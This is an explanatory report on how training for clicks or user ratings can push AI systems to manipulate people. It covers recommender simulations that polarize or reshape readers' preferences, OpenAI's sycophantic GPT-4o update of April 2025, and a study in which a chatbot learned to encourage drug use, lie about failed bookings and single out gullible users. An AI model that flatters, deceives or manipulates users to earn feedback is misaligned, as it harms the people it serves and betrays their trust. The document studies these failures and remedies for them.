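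With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, the mix of readers changed faster, and readers' interests changed both faster and more overall. Better recommendations could explain some of this, because an accurate recommender repeatedly shows people their favorite topic, and the simulated readers grow fonder of whatever they see. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared how much readers had changed at each level of accuracy. Recommenders in the outer loop caused more change than plain ones only above 60 percent accuracy, and at low accuracy they caused less. The researchers suggest that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive. Another possibility is that recommenders in the outer loop passed through low accuracy sooner, before they had much time to change anyone.

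Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, isolated the outer loop's contribution more directly. They reran the simulation with 100 random seeds and changed how the outer loop scored the recommenders. In one version, it calculated each recommender's accuracy as if readers still had their original interests, so a recommender could no longer beat its rivals by changing those interests. Readers' interests then drifted less than under ordinary scoring, with little loss of accuracy, which is good evidence that the outer loop had been rewarding the drift. But the outer loop didn't account for all of the drift, and readers' interests drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random.

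The extra steering in this case came from selection. No recommender had a model of how readers' tastes would change, and the copying program had only the accuracy scores. If the developers had stopped training and copying, the surviving recommenders would have kept predicting clicks in the same way, whatever happened to their readers.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy they call context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, in a fixed rotation. A learner that cooperates in the game still loses 1/2, but the benefit of 1 goes to the learner that takes its place. The outer loop ranks the learners against one another, so cooperating helps a competitor.

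In both unit tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level of plain learners. The main exception was the game with 10 learners and an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. With swapping, none of the Q-learning agents cooperated most of the time.

The method failed in the news simulation. Without the outer loop it mainly slowed learning, and with the outer loop it had no significant effect on how much readers changed. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this environment because the copies become different over time. One may end up with mostly sports fans and another with mostly people who follow politics, so the best recommendations differ between them.

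Farquhar and colleagues found that swapping eventually made readers' interests drift more than they did without it. The interests drifted less at first, because the recommenders learned more slowly, but training on varied readers later made the recommenders more accurate, which increased the drift. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that each recommender returns to the same copy after a full rotation, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it.

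Readers would still change even if a method removed the incentive completely. Krueger and colleagues consider this an advantage over rewarding a recommender for keeping people's preferences fixed, because that reward would give it a reason to resist changes that come from good arguments or new evidence.

### From the simulation to a real service

Krueger and colleagues emphasize that the shift in their simulation happens "by construction". They wrote the rule that makes simulated readers fonder of what they see, so the results are not evidence of whether, or how strongly, real readers respond this way. The simulation can show that adding an outer loop can increase the shift *if* readers do respond this way. Even this result depended on some of the settings, and it held as long as the types of reader were about equally common at the start and loyalty changed faster than interests.

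*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) criticizes many recommender simulations for relying on explicit ratings, never retraining the recommender, and considering only a few algorithms. Krueger and colleagues avoided the first two problems because their recommenders learn continuously from clicks. But they tested only one small network, on ten types of reader who never influence each other or read anything elsewhere.

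A company that compares recommenders in A/B tests also runs an outer loop, though a much slower one than a program that copies models every ten steps. Returning users stay in their group, so a recommender that makes its users more predictable in the first week of a test benefits in the third, even if the company didn't deliberately give it a long horizon, as some do. The next test assigns users to groups afresh, which spreads the users changed by earlier recommenders about evenly across the groups. This reassignment resembles context swapping, but it happens only between tests and has no effect within one. Running a test for longer makes its results more reliable, but it also gives a recommender more time to benefit from the changes it causes.

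Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly explored related questions instead of repeating the experiment. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested myopic training on language models. In one task, a model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide on the loan. The researchers built the data so that knowing the nationality would improve the decisions. When training credited the rewriting with the success of the later decision, the model learned to convey the nationality through its tone. For instance, it described an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. When training credited each step only with its own score, the model didn't learn to do this.

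But the trick came back when the researchers scored each rewrite by having a fixed model make the loan decision and checking the outcome. Training was still myopic, but the score now contained information about what happened later. In population-based training, such information enters instead through the choice of which learners to copy, which the *MONA* experiments did not test.

The forum post *iterative finetuning is mostly idempotent* describes an experiment that trained a small language model in repeated rounds. A trait the experimenters had planted grew stronger from round to round when each round continued from the latest version of the model, but barely grew when each round restarted from the original. The setup favored growth because the training rewarded the model for resembling its latest version more than its original one. Population-based training also continues from the models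 it has copied. Retraining a recommender from scratch would discard what the old model had learned, but the new one would still learn from users whose tastes the old one had changed.

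## Recommenders trained to maximize long-run engagement

In the simulated news service, each recommender learned only from the next click, and the reward for changing readers came from the outer loop. A recommender's own training can also provide that reward if it credits each recommendation with later clicks. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that social media algorithms already change people to get more clicks.

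### Russell's claim and the next-click reply

Russell argues that when a company trains an algorithm to maximize the probability that users click on what it shows them, "the solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable," rather than to find items that users already like. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on, and he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

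A blog post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), described the claim that they are as bold and surprising. Its author accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change users' preferences but doubted that existing ones did. Changing people is hard, so any gain from it would probably be hidden by random variation and by the much larger gain from showing people what they already like. The author also distinguished changing what people want from giving them information. For example, someone who discovers a new YouTube channel may click on its later videos without any change in taste.

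Russell's argument also requires a learner that is rewarded for later clicks, and a model trained to predict the next click is not. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, almost every social media platform mainly ranks posts by how likely the user is to engage with them at that moment. Facebook's ranking combined likes, reactions, reshares and comments, while YouTube's used each video's predicted watch time. The companies also wanted users to come back, but they had no good way to measure how a single recommendation affected whether they did.

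If a platform's recommender works like this, drift in users' preferences must have another cause. One possible cause is a feedback loop in which a user clicks on an objectionable video out of curiosity, the recommender predicts more interest in such videos, and the user gradually comes to like them. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* analyzes such loops mathematically. Another possible cause is the company's selection among recommenders, an outer loop that can favor those that change their users even when each one learns myopically.

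The Knight First Amendment Institute reports that users engage with less than 1 percent of recommended posts on most platforms, and a little over 5 percent on TikTok. Recommendation algorithms have evidently not made people very predictable, although the rates might have been even lower without them.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues describe a growing trend toward training recommenders on long-term engagement, with notable work by YouTube and Meta. They argue that such training creates an incentive to manipulate users, but concede that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders manipulate users' preferences in practice.

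### How a value function credits an early recommendation

These newer systems use reinforcement learning, which trains software to collect as much reward as possible over a sequence of actions. Many versions learn a value function, an estimate of the total reward that will follow an action. For a recommender, *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the estimated value of showing article *a* to a user with recorded history *s*. The estimate should equal the expected reward now plus *γ* times the highest value available at the next step, where *γ* is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

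Suppose a news app shows each reader two articles and earns one point per click. Readers are more likely to click on football than on politics, but a political article stirs them up, so that half of them click on another one:

| First article | Chance of a click now | Best chance of a click next | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Politics | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

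A recommender trained on the next click shows football first, while one trained on total clicks shows politics first when *γ* = 1, as in the table. The same is true for any *γ* above one half, because showing politics first yields 0.10 fewer clicks at the first step and 0.20 more at the second.

Q-learning, which the previous section described with later rewards switched off, can learn this from experience. After many readers, its estimate for a second political article settles at 0.50. Suppose its estimate for showing politics first is still 0.20, and the next reader ignores the political article. The reward is 0, but the reader is now in a situation worth 0.50, so the training program moves the estimate part of the way from 0.20 toward 0.50. If it moves a tenth of the way, the new estimate is 0.23, and the program becomes more likely to show politics first again even though the reader didn't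 click.

The later clicks don't show that anyone's tastes changed. In another version of the example, tastes are fixed. A fifth of readers click on every political article and never on football, while the rest never click on politics and click on football 37.5 percent of the time. Whether a reader clicks on a political article therefore shows which kind of reader they are. Showing politics first is again worth 0.70, with 0.20 from the first click and 0.50 from the second, because the app can then show everyone their preferred topic. Showing football first is worth about 0.61. The recommender learns nearly the same values as in the earlier version, where it changed readers' preferences rather than discovering them.

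A value function also differs from planning with an explicit user model. It predicts how many clicks will follow but doesn't represent why. A user model might represent that political articles anger readers and that angry readers click on politics. Software could use that model to search for other ways to anger them, whereas a value function is useful only for actions like those in its training. If training ended and political articles stopped angering readers, the app would still show politics first, much as the reinforced checkout model kept showing its clocks. A recommender that only looks up learned values is therefore closer to reinforced behavior with a long horizon than to planning over users. The boundary isn't sharp, because even a forecast of clicks represents a little about how people respond.

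### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) use the term "user tampering" for when a recommender manipulates users' opinions or preferences as part of a policy that maximizes long-term engagement. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, they tested whether Q-learning would find such a policy.

They first argue that the opportunity exists in almost any realistic design. Two students, Alice and Bob, have identical histories of clicking on three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos, so Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Future clicks therefore depend on a hidden variable, the user's actual interests, which recommendations can change. Reinforcement learning can exploit this causal path from recommendations through interests to later rewards without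 observing the interests directly.

In the simulation, the recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing article. It earns one point per click and barely discounts later clicks (*γ* = 0.999). It records only how many articles of each kind it has shown and how many of those the user clicked on. The five users range from "strong left" to "strong right". The strong left user starts with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance for each of the other two kinds.

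Kasirzadeh and Evans added a rule based on research in which exposure to opposing views made some social media users more polarized. Each time a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, their chance of clicking on later left-wing articles rises by 1 to 10 percent of its current value, up to a maximum of 75 percent. Right-wing users respond to left-wing articles in the same way.

The recommender learned a three-phase strategy. For roughly the first quarter of a session with a left-wing user, it tried left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed the user's leanings. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked on. For the remaining half it showed left-wing articles, which the user had become more eager for. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist user, whom the rule didn't affect, got articles that roughly matched their initial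 preferences. The strategy reappeared when the researchers retrained the recommender and when they tested it on users outside the training population.

Showing the strong left user some right-wing articles first might increase total clicks. If the recommender identified this user from the start, showing only left-wing articles would earn 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. Showing 11 right-wing articles first would multiply the chance of a click on each later left-wing article by about 1.055¹¹, or 1.80, raising it from 40 to 72 percent. The average total would then be 11 × 0.1 + 19 × 0.72, or about 14.8 clicks.

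But the recommender had to use some of its recommendations to learn what kind of user it had. The rough timings of its three phases imply a little under 12 clicks for this user. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared it with a crude baseline that recommends at random for ten steps and then sticks with the most successful source, and found that the two earned similar rewards. They consider this more concerning, because training kept producing the polarizing strategy even though a less harmful one worked about as well. It also means that the recommender gained little by polarizing users, even in a simulation whose rules rewarded doing so.

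The recommender had no explicit user model. Its click counts distinguished left-wing from right-wing users, and it had learned a value for each kind of article under each pattern of counts. Words such as "profiling" describe what the sequence accomplished, without showing that the software represented a person whose opinions it could change.

### Predicting how preferences will shift

Carroll and colleagues built a model of how users' preferences change so that companies could estimate a recommender's effect on those preferences before releasing it. The model learns from records of what users saw and chose. It estimates a user's next preferences from their history, then predicts their choices using an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices. Training adjusts the model until the predicted choices match the recorded ones.

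To forecast the effects of a new recommender, the program has the recommender choose a set of items, samples a simulated user's response, adds both to the user's history and repeats. This produces possible futures for each user without exposing anyone to the new recommender.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users so they could compare its estimates with the users' true preferences. In the simulation, a user's preferences are a direction on a circle, and an item engages the user more the closer its direction is to theirs. Users gradually adopt preferences that they expect the available content to satisfy, an idea from an economic theory of chosen preferences. All users start with preferences near 130 degrees. The researchers made users' choices less random around 80 degrees and especially around 270 degrees, so a recommender could gain engagement by moving users toward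 those regions. After training on 7,500 records of ten steps each, the model predicted preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the simulation's true rules.

The researchers also needed a way to judge the changes. They asked how engaging the chosen items would have been if users had kept their initial preferences, and if users had the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. They call the second comparison "natural preference shifts", although random recommendations are only a rough substitute for having no recommender. The penalized version was trained on the sum of ordinary engagement and these two scores. The table shows the results when the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users:

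| Training | Engagement with current preferences | With initial preferences | With "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-run training raised engagement by 31 percent over next-step training, but the recommended items had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial preferences. It also concentrated users in one region of the circle. Next-step training did the same to a lesser degree, so optimizing only for the next step was not enough to prevent the shift. The penalty kept preferences much closer to both baselines. It also reduced engagement by 30 percent compared with unpenalized long-run training, although Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight.

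A company couldn't normally train an untested recommender on real people or observe their true preferences directly, so the researchers repeated the training with the learned user model in place of the users. In the true simulation, the resulting penalized recommender did almost as well as before, with engagement of 5.48 and scores of 5.61 and 4.43 on the two baselines. The learned model was less reliable for evaluation. Its estimates for the unpenalized long-run recommender were 1.28 and 2.05 on those baselines, compared with true values of −0.08 and −1.09, so they understated the shift. The penalized recommender still scored higher under the learned model.

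The same user model can also help train a manipulative recommender. Without the penalty, a recommender trained by trial and error on the model's simulated users had engagement of 6.40 and true baseline scores of −1.24 and −1.83. Both baseline scores were lower than those of the recommender trained directly on the users. A user model built as a safeguard could therefore let a company develop a preference-shifting recommender before any real user has seen it.

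### What experiments on people show

In both studies, as in the simulated news service, the researchers programmed the simulated users with changeable preferences, which the recommenders then exploited. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setup in which the incentive to manipulate users would lead reinforcement learning to produce a recommender that did so. The results show that training for long-run engagement can find ways to exploit changeable preferences. Russell's critics doubt that a recommender can easily change real people, and these simulations don't test that.

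Evidence from people is mixed. Carroll and colleagues cite earlier studies in which changes to what people saw online affected their mood, beliefs or preferences. But the strongest recent test, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), found that more partisan recommendations had no detectable polarizing effect on attitudes toward the two political issues studied. Its four experiments had nearly 9,000 participants, who chose what to watch from manipulated recommendations on a site that imitated YouTube.

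This counts against the idea that recommendations quickly radicalize large numbers of people, but Liu and colleagues can't rule out effects from long exposure or on small, vulnerable groups. They also designed the recommendations in their experiments to be partisan. A trained recommender might find other content that changes people more, or might make them more predictable in ways unrelated to politics.

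If the roughly 2,200 people in each experiment were split evenly between two groups, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be about 4 percent of a standard deviation. With a million people in each group, it would be about 0.14 percent. A large platform could therefore detect and reward shifts in users that an academic experiment would miss. But such small shifts would probably bring small rewards, and a recommender might gain more by learning what people already like.

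The findings of other studies are hard to combine with this one's. Tech Policy Press' *From Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Rabbit Holes to Feedback Loops* argues that almost every paper defines these terms differently and that the conclusions vary with the definitions. It proposes studying the feedback between what a platform shows, what users engage with and what they think. A test of Russell's claim would need to measure all three, because clicks alone can't show whether a recommender changed a preference or found one that was already there.

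### Removing the credit for changed preferences

Carroll and colleagues' penalty gives a recommender an incentive to keep people near a chosen baseline. Farquhar and colleagues proposed path-specific objectives, which remove the incentive to move people without adding one to keep them where they are. The designers mark part of the world as "delicate", meaning it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for. They then train the software only on the effects of its actions that don't run through the delicate part, which for a recommender might be users' preferences.

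To score an action *a*, the program calculates the reward that would follow if *a* had all its usual effects except that preferences developed as they would have under some default action. Suppose the default in the news app that stirs people up is football. Showing politics first still gives a reward of 0.20, but the second step now gives only 0.30, because the calculation leaves readers with their old tastes. The total for politics falls to 0.50, below football's 0.60, so the recommender shows football. In the version where politics only reveals what readers already like, its total stays at 0.70 and the recommender still shows politics first, so this objective removes the incentive to change tastes but not the incentive to discover them.

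Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short path earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and an ordinary agent will push them into a river to get past. Under the path-specific objective, the program scores actions as though the person stayed on the path, so pushing them gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. The agent has no incentive to change the delicate part of the world, but it still responds to changes there. If the person ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short path.

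Applying this to a recommender requires a good deal of knowledge about users. The designers have to draw a causal graph of what affects what, observe preferences at least partly, and estimate how they would have developed under the default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to do the last of these:

- They can simulate users under a trusted default policy, such as random recommendations, if they have a good enough simulator.
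- They can apply a rule for how preferences usually evolve, if they know one.
- They can hold preferences fixed at their current values, if they can record them and expect little change.

All three reduced drift by similar amounts in the simulated news service, and the default policy did marginally better. The researchers knew the rules that governed the simulated readers. With real readers, an A/B test can't supply the numbers the calculation needs once effects extend beyond a single step, because the calculation concerns a reader whose tastes developed as if the app had shown football while everything else about them responded to politics, and no such reader exists. Estimates therefore depend on assumptions about how people respond, and a poor user model could leave credit for manipulation in the score or remove credit for good recommendations.

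The designers also have to decide which changes count as delicate. In the news simulation, Farquhar and colleagues protected readers' preferences but let the recommender build loyalty, because they thought a service may legitimately attract people by serving them well. Someone worried about compulsive use might treat changes in loyalty as delicate too.

Even with the right line and perfect estimates, the method guarantees safety only if preferences are stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing them are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since they already withstand pressure from many directions, but they think stability is hard to prove. A recommender with no incentive to radicalize anyone could still do so, because the article a reader finds most interesting today may also radicalize them.

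## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: user ratings, an A/B test and a launch decision

The recommenders that learned to change people's tastes did so in simulations, where researchers had decided how people would respond. In April 2025, a related problem reached real users when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. AI researchers call this behavior sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, the model also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

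### How OpenAI trained and tested its updates

Since launching GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024, OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. For each update, staff tested many small changes to the training separately, then combined them into a single model. Training began with ideal responses written by people or by other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model wrote responses to a prompt, and the training program scored them and adjusted the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score combined several reward signals, including whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked it. The weight given to each signal shaped how the model behaved.

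OpenAI then tested the finished candidate in several ways. Offline evaluations tested it on prepared sets of tasks, such as math and coding. Experts chatted with it in what the company informally called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they focused mostly on malicious users and on high-stakes topics such as suicide. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small number of users and compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between responses shown side by side, and usage patterns. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy.

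### How the new reward could tip the balance

The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer a response because it agrees with them. The update also included fresher data and changes to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

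A hypothetical example shows how changes that seem harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose a user shares a poor business plan, and the model can reply candidly or with flattery. In a standard idealization of this kind of training, the probability of reply *y* to prompt *x* is proportional to π₀(*y* | *x*) · exp(*β* *r*(*x*, *y*)). Here π₀ is the probability before reinforcement learning and *r* is the combined reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats *β* as the optimization pressure, since a larger *β* pushes the model harder toward replies with high rewards. Let the two replies be equally likely at first, let *β* be 25, and let each of two changes to the training take 0.12 from the candid reply's lead:

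| Changes to the training | Candid reply's lead in reward | Share of flattering replies |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.7% |
| One of them | 0.08 | 12% |
| Both | −0.04 | 73% |

A tester who tried either change alone would still see candid replies seven times out of eight. Combining the changes reverses the model's usual behavior, even though each has the same effect as it does alone.

This fits OpenAI's explanation but doesn't confirm it. The company called its explanation an early assessment, and its post gives no results from retraining the model without the thumbs signal. OpenAI also had evidence that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but no evidence that it did so broadly.

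### Launch and rollback

Offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered holding the update back over these doubts, but launched it because of the positive signals from users.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. People on social media soon began baiting the model with absurd questions. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* recounts that one user asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, and that ChatGPT replied that they might be closer to that than they realized. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, and on Monday, April 28, it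 started restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. Later reporting makes this remedy look less reassuring.

### The version called "HH"

The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarizes a November 2025 New York Times investigation into how OpenAI had pursued growth. Under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, daily and weekly return rates reportedly became key measures of success. One candidate for the April update, which employees called "HH", won the A/B tests because its users came back more often. The Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management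 approved it.

The Decoder's summary doesn't identify who told the Times about the label, the return rates or the warning, so these details are less certain than what OpenAI has admitted publicly. OpenAI's post independently supports the outline, which is that the A/B test was favorable, testers had doubts and the company launched anyway. OpenAI also writes that its A/B tests measured usage patterns, which could include return visits.

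OpenAI and the Times give conflicting accounts of the warning. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The Times reports that the team specifically objected that the model was sycophantic. If the Times is right, executives overruled a correct diagnosis, which is harder to excuse than overruling the vague unease that OpenAI describes. The testers' written comments would settle this, but they aren't public.

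If HH did win on return visits, a longer horizon would not have prevented the problem. A thumbs-up usually comes within moments of a response and a return visit comes hours or days later, but HH would have won on both. People may return to a chatbot because it solved their problem or because it flattered them, and a count of visits doesn't separate the two reasons.

The steering probably also began before April. The day before the rollback began, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made its personality too sycophantic, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using its thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in this way for the first time, though it had collected the data for years.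 But other user data had apparently already shaped GPT-4o.

The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* (December 2025) describes a broader shift at OpenAI toward training on users' feedback. In passages quoted by the blogger ziyunli, unnamed people involved in the training say that ChatGPT asked users to choose between two responses millions of times a day, and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Employees called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning. Engineers kept using the method because users liked the results, although some staff had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe.

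The Times also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases do not measure the harm done by the April update, which was live for less than a week.

### What each selector could see

Three selectors favored the new model, and they worked with different information:

| Selector | Chose among | Had information about |
|---|---|---|
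| Reinforcement learning | Possible responses to a prompt | The response's score on each reward signal |
| A/B test | Finished models | Average ratings, side-by-side choices and usage over the test |
| Executives | Launching or holding back the update | Offline results, A/B results and testers' doubts |

Only the training could favor flattery directly, by rewarding a flattering response over a candid one to the same prompt. The A/B test compared whole models, as Bing's experiments compared whole designs. The new model also had changes to its memory and fresher data, so users could have preferred it for those reasons, despite the flattery. To find out whether they did, OpenAI would have needed to test a less sycophantic version with the other improvements.

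The A/B test was also a poor check on the training because both used thumbs ratings. A model trained to earn more thumbs-ups should earn more of them in a test, whether or not it has become more useful. Both results partly measure users' tendency to reward agreement, so they are not fully independent evidence that the model improved.

A small test can also miss rare harm. Suppose a model seriously harms one user in 100,000. A test with 50,000 users would probably include no such case, but there would be 5,000 among the roughly 500 million people who used OpenAI's products each week at the time. Even if a case occurred during the test, it would hardly change an average, and a distressed person who kept returning for reassurance would improve the usage figures.

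The executives had the most information, and only they could have asked for more. They knew about the testers' doubts, and OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. A delay would have given staff time to build a test for sycophancy. The executives also used the reactions of a few users to predict how hundreds of millions would respond, and that prediction was wrong, or at least left out the public backlash.

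Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, argued that the episode was far more than a problem of training methods. The release process supports this view. Training made the model sycophantic, but the model reached the public because the A/B test could not detect the sycophancy and executives trusted the test over their own experts.

### Did the model plan over its users?

No published evidence shows that GPT-4o predicted how a user would react and chose its response to get that reaction. The training OpenAI describes could produce flattery as a reinforced behavior, like the countdown clocks at the imaginary shop. ChatGPT could also mirror a person's tone and use facts from their earlier conversations, but that doesn't require prediction either.

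The training process may have included a model of users even if the chatbot didn't contain one. Users haven't rated the new responses a chatbot writes during training, so developers usually train a separate reward model on past judgments to estimate how much people would like them. OpenAI didn't explain in its post how it turned thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into a reward. If it used this method, a program that predicted users' approval scored the chatbot's responses, and the chatbot only had to learn which responses scored well.

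The clumsiness of GPT-4o's flattery is some evidence against long-term planning but hardly any against short-term planning. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, remarked that people were talking about GPT-4o because it was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* quotes him as expecting skillful sycophancy, which is harder to detect, soon. A system that planned to keep its users for months would have had reason to avoid praise that people found ridiculous, but a planner with a one-step horizon, seeking only the next thumbs-up, might have flattered just as crudely.

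The lack of evidence for planning counts against it only to the extent that someone would have found evidence if planning had occurred. Suppose the initial probability that GPT-4o planned over users' responses was 10 percent. If an investigation like OpenAI's, which set out to explain a failed launch, had a 5 percent chance of revealing planning if it had occurred, finding nothing lowers the probability only to about 9.5 percent. If researchers had looked specifically for planning with methods that detect it 80 percent of the time, finding nothing would lower the probability to about 2 percent.

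To decide the question, researchers would need the April model itself and records of how each reward signal scored its responses. They could change how a user would react to praise, describe the change to the model, and see whether its responses shifted without further training. They could also look inside the network for an estimate of the user's next reaction and alter it. If the response then changed to suit the altered estimate, that would be strong evidence of planning. Outsiders have neither the model nor the records for GPT-4o, but researchers who train their own models on simulated ratings can inspect those models directly.

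### What OpenAI changed

In its May post, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior, including its personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

By August 2025, OpenAI was measuring sycophancy both offline and in A/B tests. The blog post *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes early measurements of real traffic from the technical report for GPT-5, GPT-4o's successor. Sycophantic responses were 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent among paying users. The post welcomes the improvement but warns that training against the sycophancy people notice could produce a subtler kind.

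OpenAI remained under commercial pressure. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), the company said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for. But it still tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, which it regarded as a sign of usefulness. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o that month, many users complained that it lacked the rapport they had built up with GPT-4o, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes. OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers, and in October Altman promised a version with more of what people had liked about GPT-4o. According to The Decoder's summary of the Times investigation, OpenAI also aimed to raise daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

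In December, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to a memo quoted by The Wall Street Journal. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that he hadn't specified which fixes should come first. The Journal's account suggests that OpenAI meant to keep training on users' reactions while limiting the harm from doing so.

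OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. Outside researchers have since found newer models safer, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* (October 2026). One study it cites found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. The nonprofit laboratory Transluce found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions.

OpenAI's 2026 launch documents describe some of its tests. *GPT-5.4 Thinking* reports safety results on conversations chosen to represent difficult cases from real use, and *GPT-5.5* states that its results come from offline evaluations unless otherwise noted. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published an equally detailed account of how it now uses users' ratings in training, or of how much weight executives give a favorable A/B test when deciding on a launch.

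## Chatbots trained on simulated user ratings that learned to single out gullible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, published five months before OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update. The chatbot learned to encourage drug use and to invent restaurant bookings. When only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, it learned to encourage those users and behave normally with everyone else. Because the users were simulated, the researchers could change what set the 2 percent apart and train the chatbot again, which makes the experiment useful for studying whether a chatbot must predict how people will respond in order to target them.

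### The training loop

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters that had already been through safety training. Each round of the experiment had four steps:

1. The chatbot talks with simulated users. Another language model wrote about 130,000 opening situations for them, and no situation comes up twice in a training run.
2. A language model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10.
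3. A program labels the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs down.
4. A training program updates the chatbot on the labeled conversations, and the next round starts with the new version.

The update method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, makes replies like the thumbs-up examples more likely and replies like the thumbs-down examples less likely. It doesn't need pairs of answers to the same prompt, so a company could use it on the ratings users already leave.

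Williams and colleagues blame the harmful results on the feedback rather than on this training method. A simpler method, training only on the best conversations, gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably.

### What the chatbot learned in four settings

| Setting | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Discouraged harmful habits | Encouraged drug use, theft and violence |
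| Booking assistance | Generally admitted that a booking had failed | Claimed success, avoided the subject or talked the user out of booking |
| Advice on actions | Mostly cautious, with some lapses | Left out the risks, so more users took the harmful action |
| Political questions | Often agreed with the user | Agreed even with extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. In therapy conversations on the most dangerous topics, the measured rate of harm reached 100 percent. This surprised the researchers because new behavior arises under this training method only through random variation in the chatbot's replies, and the original chatbot almost always behaved well.

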